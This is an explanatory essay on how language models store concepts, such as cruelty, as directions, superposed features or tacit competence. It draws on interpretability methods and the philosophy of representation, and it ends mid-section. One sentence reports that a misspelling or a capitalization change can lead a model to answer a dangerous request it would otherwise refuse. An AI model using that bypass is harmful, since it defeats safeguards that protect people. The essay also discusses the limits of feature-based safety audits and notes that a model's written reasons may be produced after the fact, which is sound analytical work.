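# Explicit and implicit representations in AI systems, and whether learned internal symbols can encode fuzzy human concepts

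## Background: how language models store information, and what the question asks

In the study of AI systems, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that reason. A representation is explicit if its content has its own identifiable state that a simple operation can read, and implicit if the content takes more work to derive. The distinction matters for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from text and store what they learn as long lists of numbers, with no written record of what the numbers mean. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, have found parts of these lists that act somewhat like symbols for concepts. They still disagree about how closely these parts resemble symbols and how useful the findings are.

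Some concepts, such as cruelty, are harder to define than others. Most people would call it cruel to pull the wings off a fly for fun. A vet who hurts a dog while setting its leg is not cruel, and a joke at a shy colleague's expense may or may not be. People sort such cases fairly well, but few could state the rule they use. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) distinguishes two ways to specify what a concept covers, by pointing to the things that fall under it or by listing the properties a thing must have. People can easily point to examples of cruelty, but nobody has a satisfactory list of its properties. A language model that has learned anything about cruelty has also learned it mostly from examples, and how it stores what it has learned is an empirical question.

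### Named variables and unnamed numbers

Suppose a programmer writes an animal catalogue by hand, with a variable called "bird" that is true for sparrows and false for cats. Anyone who opens the file can find the variable, but its name is only for the programmer's benefit. The program would run the same way if the variable were called "G1073". In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used this fact to criticize AI programs that stored claims such as "happiness is a state of mind" as links between named nodes. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, retells and extends his test, which is to replace the suggestive English names with arbitrary codes and see whether anyone can still work out what the program is about. Nobody could do this for the happiness program, because only its label connected the node with happiness.

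A trained network contains only arbitrary codes, with no labels for what they represent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the interpretability researcher to an engineer who has a compiled program without its source code. The engineer must first work out where each variable begins and ends in memory, then what it stands for. In a network, the learned weights correspond to the program's instructions, and the numbers computed on a given input correspond to its memory. A neuron is one of these numbers. Researchers mostly study patterns across many neurons instead of treating each neuron as a variable, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and Freiesleben's review found very weak evidence for concepts in single units.

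### One sentence through a language model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose dimensions are public. Before the model processes an unfinished sentence such as "The boy pulled the wings off the fly because he was", a program splits it into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. Each token has its own row of 2,880 numbers in a large table called the embedding matrix. At this stage, the numbers for "fly" are the same whether the fly is an insect or an angler's lure, and they contain no information about the boy.

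The lists then pass through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a second step, which transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the numbers already there, so each list still has 2,880 numbers after every layer. The list at a given position after a given layer is called an activation vector. By the upper layers, the activation vector at "was" can carry information about the whole scene, including the harm and the lack of any good reason for it, but nothing labels which of the 2,880 numbers carry which information.

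After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "was" by another table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "Bored" might get a high probability, "cruel" a somewhat lower one and "Tuesday" one near zero. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it and runs the whole procedure again.

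If each word of the example is one token, the eleven positions and 36 layers produce 396 activation vectors, or about 1.1 million numbers. Other models differ mainly in size. Pythia-70m, a small model popular in research, has 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

### Concepts as directions

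An activation vector of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space with 2,880 axes. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in that space, and the vector is roughly the sum of the directions for all the concepts that apply, each scaled by how much it applies. In symbols:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + ρ₃(x)·w₃ + …

Here h(x) is the activation vector for the input x, each w is the direction of one concept, and each ρ(x) is a number for how far that concept applies to x. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the encoding of "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Plain addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, which is a serious limit for anything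 meant to serve as a symbol. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders that the model sets anew for each input. The comparison suits a concept like cruelty, which can apply to a greater or lesser degree, because a slider can be set partway.

The best-known evidence came from word vectors, in which the step from "queen" to "king" roughly equals the step from "woman" to "man". This evidence is inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. A feature here is a property that the model is said to represent. The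 strong version is false as it stands, since some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that are not directions.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a model represents a concept as a direction becomes testable only when it names the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs. For example, a researcher can check whether cruelty is a direction in a particular model, at layer 20, across a particular set of stories. The claim that concepts are directions is too general to test directly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

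### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 2,880 axes has room for at most 2,880 directions at right angles to one another, and people write about far more things than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more things than they have axes by using directions that overlap, which they called superposition. They found this arrangement in small artificial networks that they trained.

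For example, three concepts can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart: cruelty at (1, 0), French text at (−0.5, 0.87) and dogs at (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the activation vector by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a reading for that concept. Any negative reading is then set to zero, as many networks do at each step anyway.

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Raw readings: cruelty, French, dogs | Negatives set to zero |
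|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cruelty and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone can be recovered perfectly, but two that occur together are each recovered at only half strength. A cruel French story about a dog has all three properties, yet it is indistinguishable from a text with none of them. The arrangement works well only if concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so that they rarely occur together.

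Adding dimensions greatly reduces the overlap that directions must have. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical lower bound on this overlap, measured from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same line. With d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, but only about 0.04 for 16,384 directions in 512 dimensions. The directions in a real network may overlap much more. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks.

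Superposition also makes the choice of reading method important. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts stored in one number, with +1 for the first, −1 for the second, and 0 for neither or both. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of texts, a method that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variation in each. The best linear method, which can only rescale and shift the number, recovers at most half.

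### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activation vectors. For cruelty, the researcher might collect a few thousand short stories, label each as cruel or not, run them through the model and fit a formula that separates the two groups of vectors. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of a given concept in a passage, and record the resulting activations. The concept could be cruelty. If the formula works on new stories, the vectors contain information about cruelty or about something that accompanies it in those stories. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe was not trained to read. Lee and colleagues describe a model that had learned only from move sequences in the board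 game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones managed 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information.

A probe needs a concept that someone has named in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without one. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that is zero on most inputs. For Pythia-70m, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents for vectors of 512 numbers, or 32 latents per dimension. If the network does store features in superposition, the SAE is an attempt to separate them. People then read the texts on which a latent is strong and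 describe it, for example as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". The result is a candidate vocabulary that deserves some suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simpler linear methods. A second SAE trained on the same model may also learn a different dictionary.

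Steering tests whether a direction has any effect. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation vectors while the model is writing, then compares the text with the model's normal output. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, amplified the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began mentioning the bridge in its answers. This is evidence of cause and effect, which a probe cannot provide, but it does not establish what the direction means. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may also capture whatever else varies with the concept in that set. If most of the cruel stories in the set involve animals, for example, the "cruelty" direction will partly represent animals. The method also depends on the linear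 hypothesis, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes clear, so there is little reason to expect clean results for a concept that does not lie close to a single direction.

### Five separate questions

The claim that a model "has a concept of cruelty" could refer to any of several findings. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from statistical presence alone to an account that predicts how the network will behave under interventions the account was not fitted to. Whether learned internal symbols can encode fuzzy human concepts, and whether it helps if they do, depends on five questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

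1. Is the concept there? Information alone is too little. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, yet nobody navigates by that, so the map does not represent it. In the same way, a state that varies with cruelty represents cruelty only if the model's behaviour depends on it for that reason.

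2. Is it explicit? A model might have one direction for cruelty. It might instead hold pain, intention and excuse separately and derive the verdict whenever a text calls for it. Or its grasp of cruelty might be tacit, with no state of its own and visible only in how the whole system behaves.

3. Does it keep one meaning? A direction that tracks cruelty in children's stories may track something else in court judgments, or after the developer retrains the model.

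4. Does it match the human concept? The fly and the vet are easy to tell apart on many grounds, including bad ones such as the presence of a clinic. Cases like the joke at the colleague's expense are a better test, because there a match would have to reproduce people's hesitation as well as their verdicts. Some internal states may match no human concept at all. Olah is dissatisfied with defining features as properties that people can articulate, precisely because the definition rules such states out.

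5. Does explicitness make the system more reliable? A model could have a clear internal marker for cruelty and write cruel things regardless, and another could behave decently with no such marker anywhere. An explicit state might still let an overseer spot trouble early, which is a different benefit from better conduct by the model itself and needs its own evidence.

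## Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

A language model might have a direction in its activations for cruelty, or it might compute cruelty each time from pain and intention. Philosophers disagree about which arrangements count as explicit representation. Some definitions depend on what the system stores, and others on how much work it takes to extract the content. These definitions sometimes classify the same case in opposite ways, so the claim that a model represents something explicitly means little unless "explicitly" is defined.

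### Dennett's three kinds

The best-known version of the distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1982 paper "Styles of Mental Representation". Spitzer (2016) describes the three kinds in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical item in a system that has a meaning and that the system can interpret and use, such as the sentence "All donkeys have ears" in a database. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn that conclusion.

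This definition of "implicit" is very broad. It implies that a program that stores the axioms of arithmetic also implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that no computer could ever finish proving. Dennett used a separate term, "potentially explicit", for what a system can derive. This narrower class is the useful one for language models, because a conclusion that a model could never reach cannot affect what it writes.

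Dennett's example of the third kind, tacit representation, is a pocket calculator. When someone types 2 + 2, the calculator has explicit states for the two inputs, the answer 4 and some interim results, but its circuits produce the answer without looking up a rule of addition. Another calculator could look up each sum in a stored table, whose entries would be explicit, and a user could not tell the two calculators apart by typing in sums.

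Whether the calculator's circuits represent anything is debatable. Spitzer argues that they do, using the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. In an everyday sense of "information", the circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers designed them for that purpose. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, is stricter. He compares a program that merely executes a rule to a rubber band, which "executes" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. For Cummins, a system knows only what it can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. The rubber band is a difficult case for Spitzer, since manufacturers also make rubber bands to stretch. She would have to say that the circuits have the function of carrying information while the band only has the function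 of stretching, and it is not obvious how to draw that distinction. But the dispute is mostly about the word "representation", and on either view the calculator adds correctly without any state that stands for the rule.

Cummins takes his main example from Dennett. A designer of chess programs said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program had that meaning. Cummins describes several ways this could come about:

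- The program might consider its pieces in order, from the lowest rated to the highest, and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon.
- Its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor enough that good opponents can draw the queen out. The tendency then depends on the opponents as well as the program, just as "two lefts and a right" leads to a particular house only from the right starting point.
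- The program might contain an instruction to move the queen early and execute it, without any representation of that instruction that it could reason about.

Someone who searched the program for a state meaning "queen out early" would find nothing in the first two cases. In the third, they would find an instruction in the code, but nothing among the facts the program stores about the game.

### How much work the reader has to do

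Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit if a system can extract it in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the amount of material.

Numerals illustrate the idea. The last digit of a decimal number shows whether it is even, however long the number is. One way to check whether it is divisible by three is to add up all the digits, which takes longer for longer numbers. In base three the situation is reversed. Twelve is written 110, for one nine, one three and no ones. The final 0 shows that it is divisible by three, but checking whether it is even requires adding the digits. The decimal numeral 12 and the base-three numeral 110 represent the same number and so carry the same information, but each makes a different property easy to read.

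*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) describes two approaches that Kirsh had named, a structural view and a process view, as starting from opposite assumptions. It proposes a middle position that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. A graded view seems right for neural networks, where one property may be readable with a single multiplication while another may take several layers of processing.

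For language models, constant time is too loose a test if taken literally. gpt-oss-120b uses all 36 of its layers for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, so anything it can compute before producing the next token takes at most 36 layers. If the test counts layers as steps, everything the model can compute in one pass would be explicit from the start. A better test specifies the permitted operation in advance. Interpretability researchers often choose a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation vector by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

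### The same information for two readers

Suppose a system stores two bits, a and b. Their exclusive-or is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two bits determine their exclusive-or, but no linear threshold on them gets all four cases right.

To see why, suppose a probe outputs 1 whenever w₁a + w₂b is greater than some threshold t. It must output 0 for (0, 0), so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The probe will therefore output 1 for (1, 1), where the correct output is 0. It can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by outputting 1 whenever a + b is greater than 0.5.

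If the system also stores the product ab as a third number, the formula a + b − 2ab gives the exclusive-or exactly.

| a | b | ab | Exclusive-or | Answer from "a + b > 0.5" | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

The third number adds no information, because it is the product of a and b. It only lets a linear reader recover the exclusive-or, which a reader that can multiply could already do from a and b. So whether the exclusive-or is explicit depends on the reader as well as on what the system stores, and a claim of explicitness should specify the reader.

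A language model's representations matter mainly for how the rest of the model uses them, and the rest of the model can compute more than a linear probe can. The second step in each layer is nonlinear and can compute an exclusive-or from the two bits. The next layer may therefore be able to compute in one step a property that a linear probe fails to find.

A linear probe can also detect a concept that the model itself never computes. Suppose a model has one number, 1 or 0, for whether an act causes harm and another for whether the harm is justified. Suppose also, crudely, that an act is cruel if it causes harm without justification. Harm minus justification then equals 1 for cruel acts and 0 or −1 for all others, so a linear probe could identify cruelty perfectly by combining the two numbers, even if the model never combined them. To find out whether the model has a state for cruelty or only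 the two separate numbers, a researcher has to study what the later layers respond to.

### Tacit knowledge that researchers can locate

The philosopher Martin Davies used "tacit" in a different sense from Dennett, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account to language models. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed. It merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour fits. Conformity is a weak condition, because many rules can fit the same behaviour. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils.

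For tacit knowledge, Davies required more than conformity but less than a stored rule. Budding explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. The inputs and outputs must have meanings. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower clearly do.
2. The processing must follow the pattern of those meanings. One internal mechanism should handle all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and another should handle those about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies called this causal systematicity.
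3. Inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism.

The second condition rules out a network that has memorized every sentence separately. Such a network could give the same answers as one with a shared mechanism, but an intervention would distinguish the two. Changing the shared mechanism would alter the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while changing one memorized link would alter only one answer.

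Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. In the networks he considered, the pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases have no common property to guide the processing. Budding replies that the property need not be identical. Similar inputs only have to lie close together in the model's vector space, which she attributes to the embedding layer. But the embedding layer can explain only part of this closeness. It gives a token the same vector in every context, so at that stage "coffee" is identical in both phrases and meets even Davies's strict condition. Paraphrases that share few words are harder, and the model can bring them together only in later layers, which combine each token with its context. Budding's argument still works if it relies on those layers.

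Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer correctly completed prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Then they restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to the second step of certain middle layers, which they took to work like an index, with the subject as the key and its properties as the value. Finally, they changed the weights there so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a single mechanism handled the fact.

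Budding calls this evidence preliminary, with good reason. Neither result was perfect. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the first stage of the method may not reliably show where a fact is located. The mechanism may also extend over several layers. The experiment is better evidence that sentences about the same fact share some processing than it is of where that processing happens.

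An editable fact of this kind is explicit under some definitions and tacit under others. It is explicit under a literal reading of Kirsh's test, because the model retrieves it within a fixed number of layers. Budding calls it tacit, because nobody can read it without special tools and much interpretation, but she adds that it is tacit only relative to an observer. In a second sense, a structure is tacit if nobody could describe its content even in principle. A fact that researchers can find, describe and change is not tacit in that sense. Dennett's calculator differs because it has no separate state that stands for the rule of addition, although engineers can describe the rule and know which circuits carry it out.

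### Marking a concept and stating its criteria

Even under a single definition of "explicit", the claim that a model represents cruelty explicitly could mean that it has an explicit state marking an act as cruel, or that it has explicitly stated rules for when an act counts as cruel.

Suppose a model has a direction that gives a high reading for a boy who pulls the wings off a fly and a low one for a vet who sets a dog's leg. If later layers use that reading to produce the model's output, the model has an explicit marker for cruelty, but it may still have no explicit criteria for it. The computation that distinguishes the two cases is spread across the weights of the earlier layers, and no part of the network need contain anything like "harm for its own sake". The numbers that define the direction don't provide the criteria either, because they specify how to read the marker but not what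 sets it.

Markers with the same name can depend on different criteria. A model might mark a text as Arabic based on its alphabet alone, or on both its alphabet and its grammar. The two markers would agree on most texts, but the one based on the alphabet alone would also respond to Persian, which uses a version of the same alphabet. Researchers who find only the marker know where the result is in the model, but not how the model arrives at it.

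A system can also have criteria without a marker. A developer could put a written definition of cruelty in the model's instructions, and the model could then process a story without any internal state that records whether the definition applies. Cummins similarly distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. His example is a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. The program might store the fact that an unplugged appliance will not start, and infer from it that it should check the plug. Or it might contain an instruction to check the plug whenever an appliance does not start. The second program is likely to be faster, but it has no fact about plugs that it could use for anything else. Similarly, a model with a cruelty marker and no criteria could respond to cruelty but would have no rule it could examine.

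Written reasoning is explicit in another way, because it can state a criterion that any reader can check. For example, a model can write "This is cruel because he did it for fun" before it gives a verdict. Because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it continues, this sentence can also influence what it writes next. But the model may have reached its verdict by some other route and produced the reason afterwards, as people sometimes do. A model might also have a reliable internal marker and give a poor explanation, or none. Written reasons and internal markers are therefore weak evidence about each other.

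### The regress argument

Some interpretability research has assumed that a long enough list of a model's features would amount to a complete description of the model. This would require everything the network computes with to have its own explicit state, and people to be able to understand each one. Dennett attacked a similar assumption about the mind, that a system can model or know something only by representing it explicitly. His argument runs as follows:

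1. Suppose that a system can use a piece of knowledge only by consulting an explicit representation of it.
2. Consulting a representation also takes knowledge. The system has to find the right one and apply it correctly to the case at hand.
3. By the first step, the system can use this further knowledge only by consulting another explicit representation, which takes yet more knowledge, and so on without end.
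4. No system that finishes a task in a finite time can go through an endless series of consultations.
5. So at some point the system must do the right thing without consulting a representation of how to do it, and the supposition is false.

Dennett credited the underlying idea to Gilbert Ryle, who argued against the view that intelligent action always starts with thinking about a rule. Ryle pointed out that people can also think about rules well or badly, so on that view they would first have to think about another rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns against restating his argument in terms of mental representations, because that would bring back the difficulties he wanted to remove. The version about representations therefore needs its own defense.

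The second step is the easiest to dispute. One could say that a computer's processor needs no knowledge to fetch an instruction and carry it out, because this is mere mechanism. Anyone who says this stops the regress but concedes Dennett's point that part of the system's competence lies in a mechanism that no internal state describes. The concession is small, because in an ordinary computer the mechanism can be confined to the lowest level while programmers write out everything above it. The argument shows that some competence must be tacit, but not how much, or whether it includes anything as interesting as cruelty.

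Applied to a neural network, the argument does count against a bare list of features. If a model recognizes cruelty by activating a direction for cruelty, the list leaves out the weights, which determine when the direction activates and how the model uses it. Researchers who also trace how the weights turn some features into others can avoid this objection, though they may still find parts of the computation that do not break down into features.

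### A knight, a search and a bacterium

A chess network that plays legal moves probably has an explicit representation of the board, much as the Othello model has directions for "my stone" and "your stone". But an internal board does not explain how the network knows where a knight can go, because the network must still get from the knight's position on that board to its possible moves. It might have a state for the general rule, two squares in one direction and one to the side, and apply it each time. Or it might have many separate links, such as one from a knight on b1 to the squares a3, c3 and d2. An empty board has 336 possible knight moves, so a network could easily learn them all as separate links and play correctly with no state for the rule.

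Dennett's category would cover the second network, since the rule shows only in how the whole system behaves. Davies would say that this network merely conforms to the rule, because no common mechanism handles the different squares. An experiment could distinguish the two networks by damaging parts of each. If damage to one component disrupted knight moves all over the board, that would suggest a shared mechanism. In the second network, damage to a single link would affect only a square or two.

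AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. It might choose move A over move B because the positions that follow A turned out better in the search. The program explicitly represents the value the network gives each position and the final choice of A. But the reason for the choice is spread over many positions, and the program may have no state that means "A is better because it traps the bishop".

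The example is less clear-cut than the knight. If the program keeps its search tree in memory, an analyst could reconstruct from the stored values why A came out ahead. The reason would then be implicit in Dennett's sense, since it follows from what the program stores. If the program discarded the tree and kept only the move, the reason would be closer to tacit. AlphaZero shows that a system can choose well without an explicit reason, but language models have no built-in tree search, so the example leaves open whether they do the same.

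The third case is an organism that pursues a goal it does not represent. A bacterium swims towards food, repairs its DNA and divides when it has grown enough. These behaviours tend to spread its genes, and a biologist can predict a lot by treating it as if it wanted to spread them. But it has no internal representation of reproductive success to check its behaviour against. Spitzer's example is the female cricket, which finds a male by following his song. The philosopher Andy Clark describes how her hearing tube is tuned to the song of her own species, and how each burst of song makes her turn and move some way towards it. She does not need a map of her surroundings or a plan of the route.

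Clark concludes that the cricket finds a mate without anything worth calling an internal representation, while Spitzer calls her physical make-up a tacit representation of how to do so. Clark's description fits better if a representation has to be an internal state that the system uses because it carries information about something. Either way, the bacterium has no internal state for "spread my genes" that someone could find and edit to change its goal. A language model could have a goal or habit of the same kind, made up of many separate tendencies.

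### Finding examples and completing the list

However, researchers have found many important things represented as directions inside language models. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a famous example. Another direction strongly affects whether a chat model refuses a request. These results are hard to dismiss because changing the direction changes the behaviour, and they refute the view that neural networks are entirely tacit.

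Successful examples do not conflict with the regress argument, whose conclusion is only that some competence must be tacit. The disagreement is about what one may conclude from them. A researcher who wants to know whether a certain model has a usable direction for cruelty can look for one and test it, and tacit processing elsewhere does not affect the result. A researcher who wants a complete list, for instance to support a claim that a model is safe, must also assume that every relevant content has its own state, that the method can detect all those states, and that people can tell what each one means. The last assumption can fail even for explicit states. For example, a network might have a state that counts how many times it has repeated some internal step, and this number could be easy to read and important to the computation while corresponding to nothing in the text.

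Adding more entries to the list does not remove these assumptions. A larger sparse autoencoder may find directions that a smaller one missed, but it will not find a tendency that has no direction. For the same reason, a failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If researchers look for a cruelty direction and find nothing, the model may still write cruel things predictably, just as the rival's chess program kept bringing out its queen.

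## When an internal vector counts as a symbol

A state can be explicit without being a symbol. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with temperature, and the heating depends on the bend, but a bend that represents "warm" cannot be combined with anything else. The word "cruel" can describe a boy, a landlord or a joke, and it contributes much the same meaning each time. Researchers who call parts of activation vectors symbols are claiming that these parts can be combined and reused more like words than like the strip's bend.

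An internal symbol has to meet four conditions:

1. The same state recurs when the same content does. If a model has a symbol for cruelty, roughly the same state should appear for a cruel boy and a cruel landlord.
2. The state combines systematically with others. A model that can represent a cruel boy and a kind vet should also be able to represent a kind boy and a cruel vet.
3. The combination marks the role of each part. A vector that contains only "cruel", "kind", "boy" and "vet" leaves open who was cruel.
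4. The model's behaviour depends on the state.

None of these conditions requires a state to be all or nothing, so a graded state could be a symbol. The second and third conditions are the hardest for a neural network to meet, and people have argued about them since the 1980s.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time could not be good models of the mind because they lacked systematic structure. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A traditional symbol system guarantees this because it builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rules, but learning from examples does not guarantee it. Fodor and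 Pylyshyn also pointed out that people can keep forming new sentences, going from "It's raining" to "She knows that it's raining" to "He believes that she knows that it's raining", with no obvious limit.

They held that a network could behave systematically only by implementing a symbol system, so a network that did behave systematically would not have refuted them. The network would be the hardware, and the symbols would still explain its behavior. Their main opponents thought successful networks would make symbols unnecessary, except as a rough description of what the networks do.

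According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics mostly replied that some specialized networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that people are less so. Language models have since made the first reply much stronger. In one analysis, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. But a misspelling or a change of capitalization can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, which looks more like the piecemeal competence Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

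The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered with a proposal for how a network could store structured combinations of symbols in vectors. He introduced it at a conference in 1987 and published a longer version in 1990. He also defended a middle position, limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only ever realize them approximately. In 1990 he thought the available learning methods were too weak for a network to learn such representations of language by itself. If one ever did, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how its representations worked.

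### The binding problem

Smolensky's proposal addresses the binding problem, which is how a network keeps track of which pieces of information belong together. If the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats."

One remedy is to give each combination its own direction, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but the number of directions grows quickly. Giving each of the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary a separate direction for each of 100 positions would require about 20 million directions. The two directions for cats would also be unrelated, so a model that had learned about cats as subjects would have to learn the same things again for cats as objects.

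A tensor product representation instead has one set of vectors for contents, called fillers, and another for positions, called roles. Here the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Binding a filler to a role multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role and arranges the products in a grid. A filler (a, b) and a role (c, d) give a grid with the rows (ac, ad) and (bc, bd). The code for a sentence is the sum of its grids. In the table below, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid. The table omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

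| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1, 0; 0, 0] | [0, 0; 0, 1] | [1, 0; 0, 1] |
| Dogs chase cats | [0, 0; 1, 0] | [0, 1; 0, 0] | [0, 1; 1, 0] |

The two sentences now have different codes. To recover the subject, multiply each row of the sum by the subject role, entry by entry, and add the products:

- For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the second gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is "cats".
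- For "dogs chase cats", the first row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0 and the second gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. The result is (0, 1), which is "dogs".

Multiplying by the object role recovers the object in the same way.

The calculation is this simple because the two roles are at right angles. If the object role were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the roles would overlap, and "Cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the subject role would then give (1, 0.6), which is "cats" with some "dogs" mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) would still give exactly (1, 0), or "cats", because that vector's dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that such a vector always exists if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others.

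A real activation vector is a list of numbers, with no visible grid. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow one more step, which multiplies the summed grid by a fixed matrix W and adds a fixed vector b:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the binding operation. The extra step stretches, rotates and shifts the space. Afterwards there may be no single number that represents cats or the subject role, although a later layer can easily undo the change.

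A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that such a code has no real parts, because the contribution of "cats" is spread over every number in the transformed vector, whereas the word is physically present in a written sentence. This objection holds only if the network cannot respond to that contribution separately. To test this, researchers can subtract one filler and its role from a network's vector, add another pair, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

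### A graded filler in a discrete role

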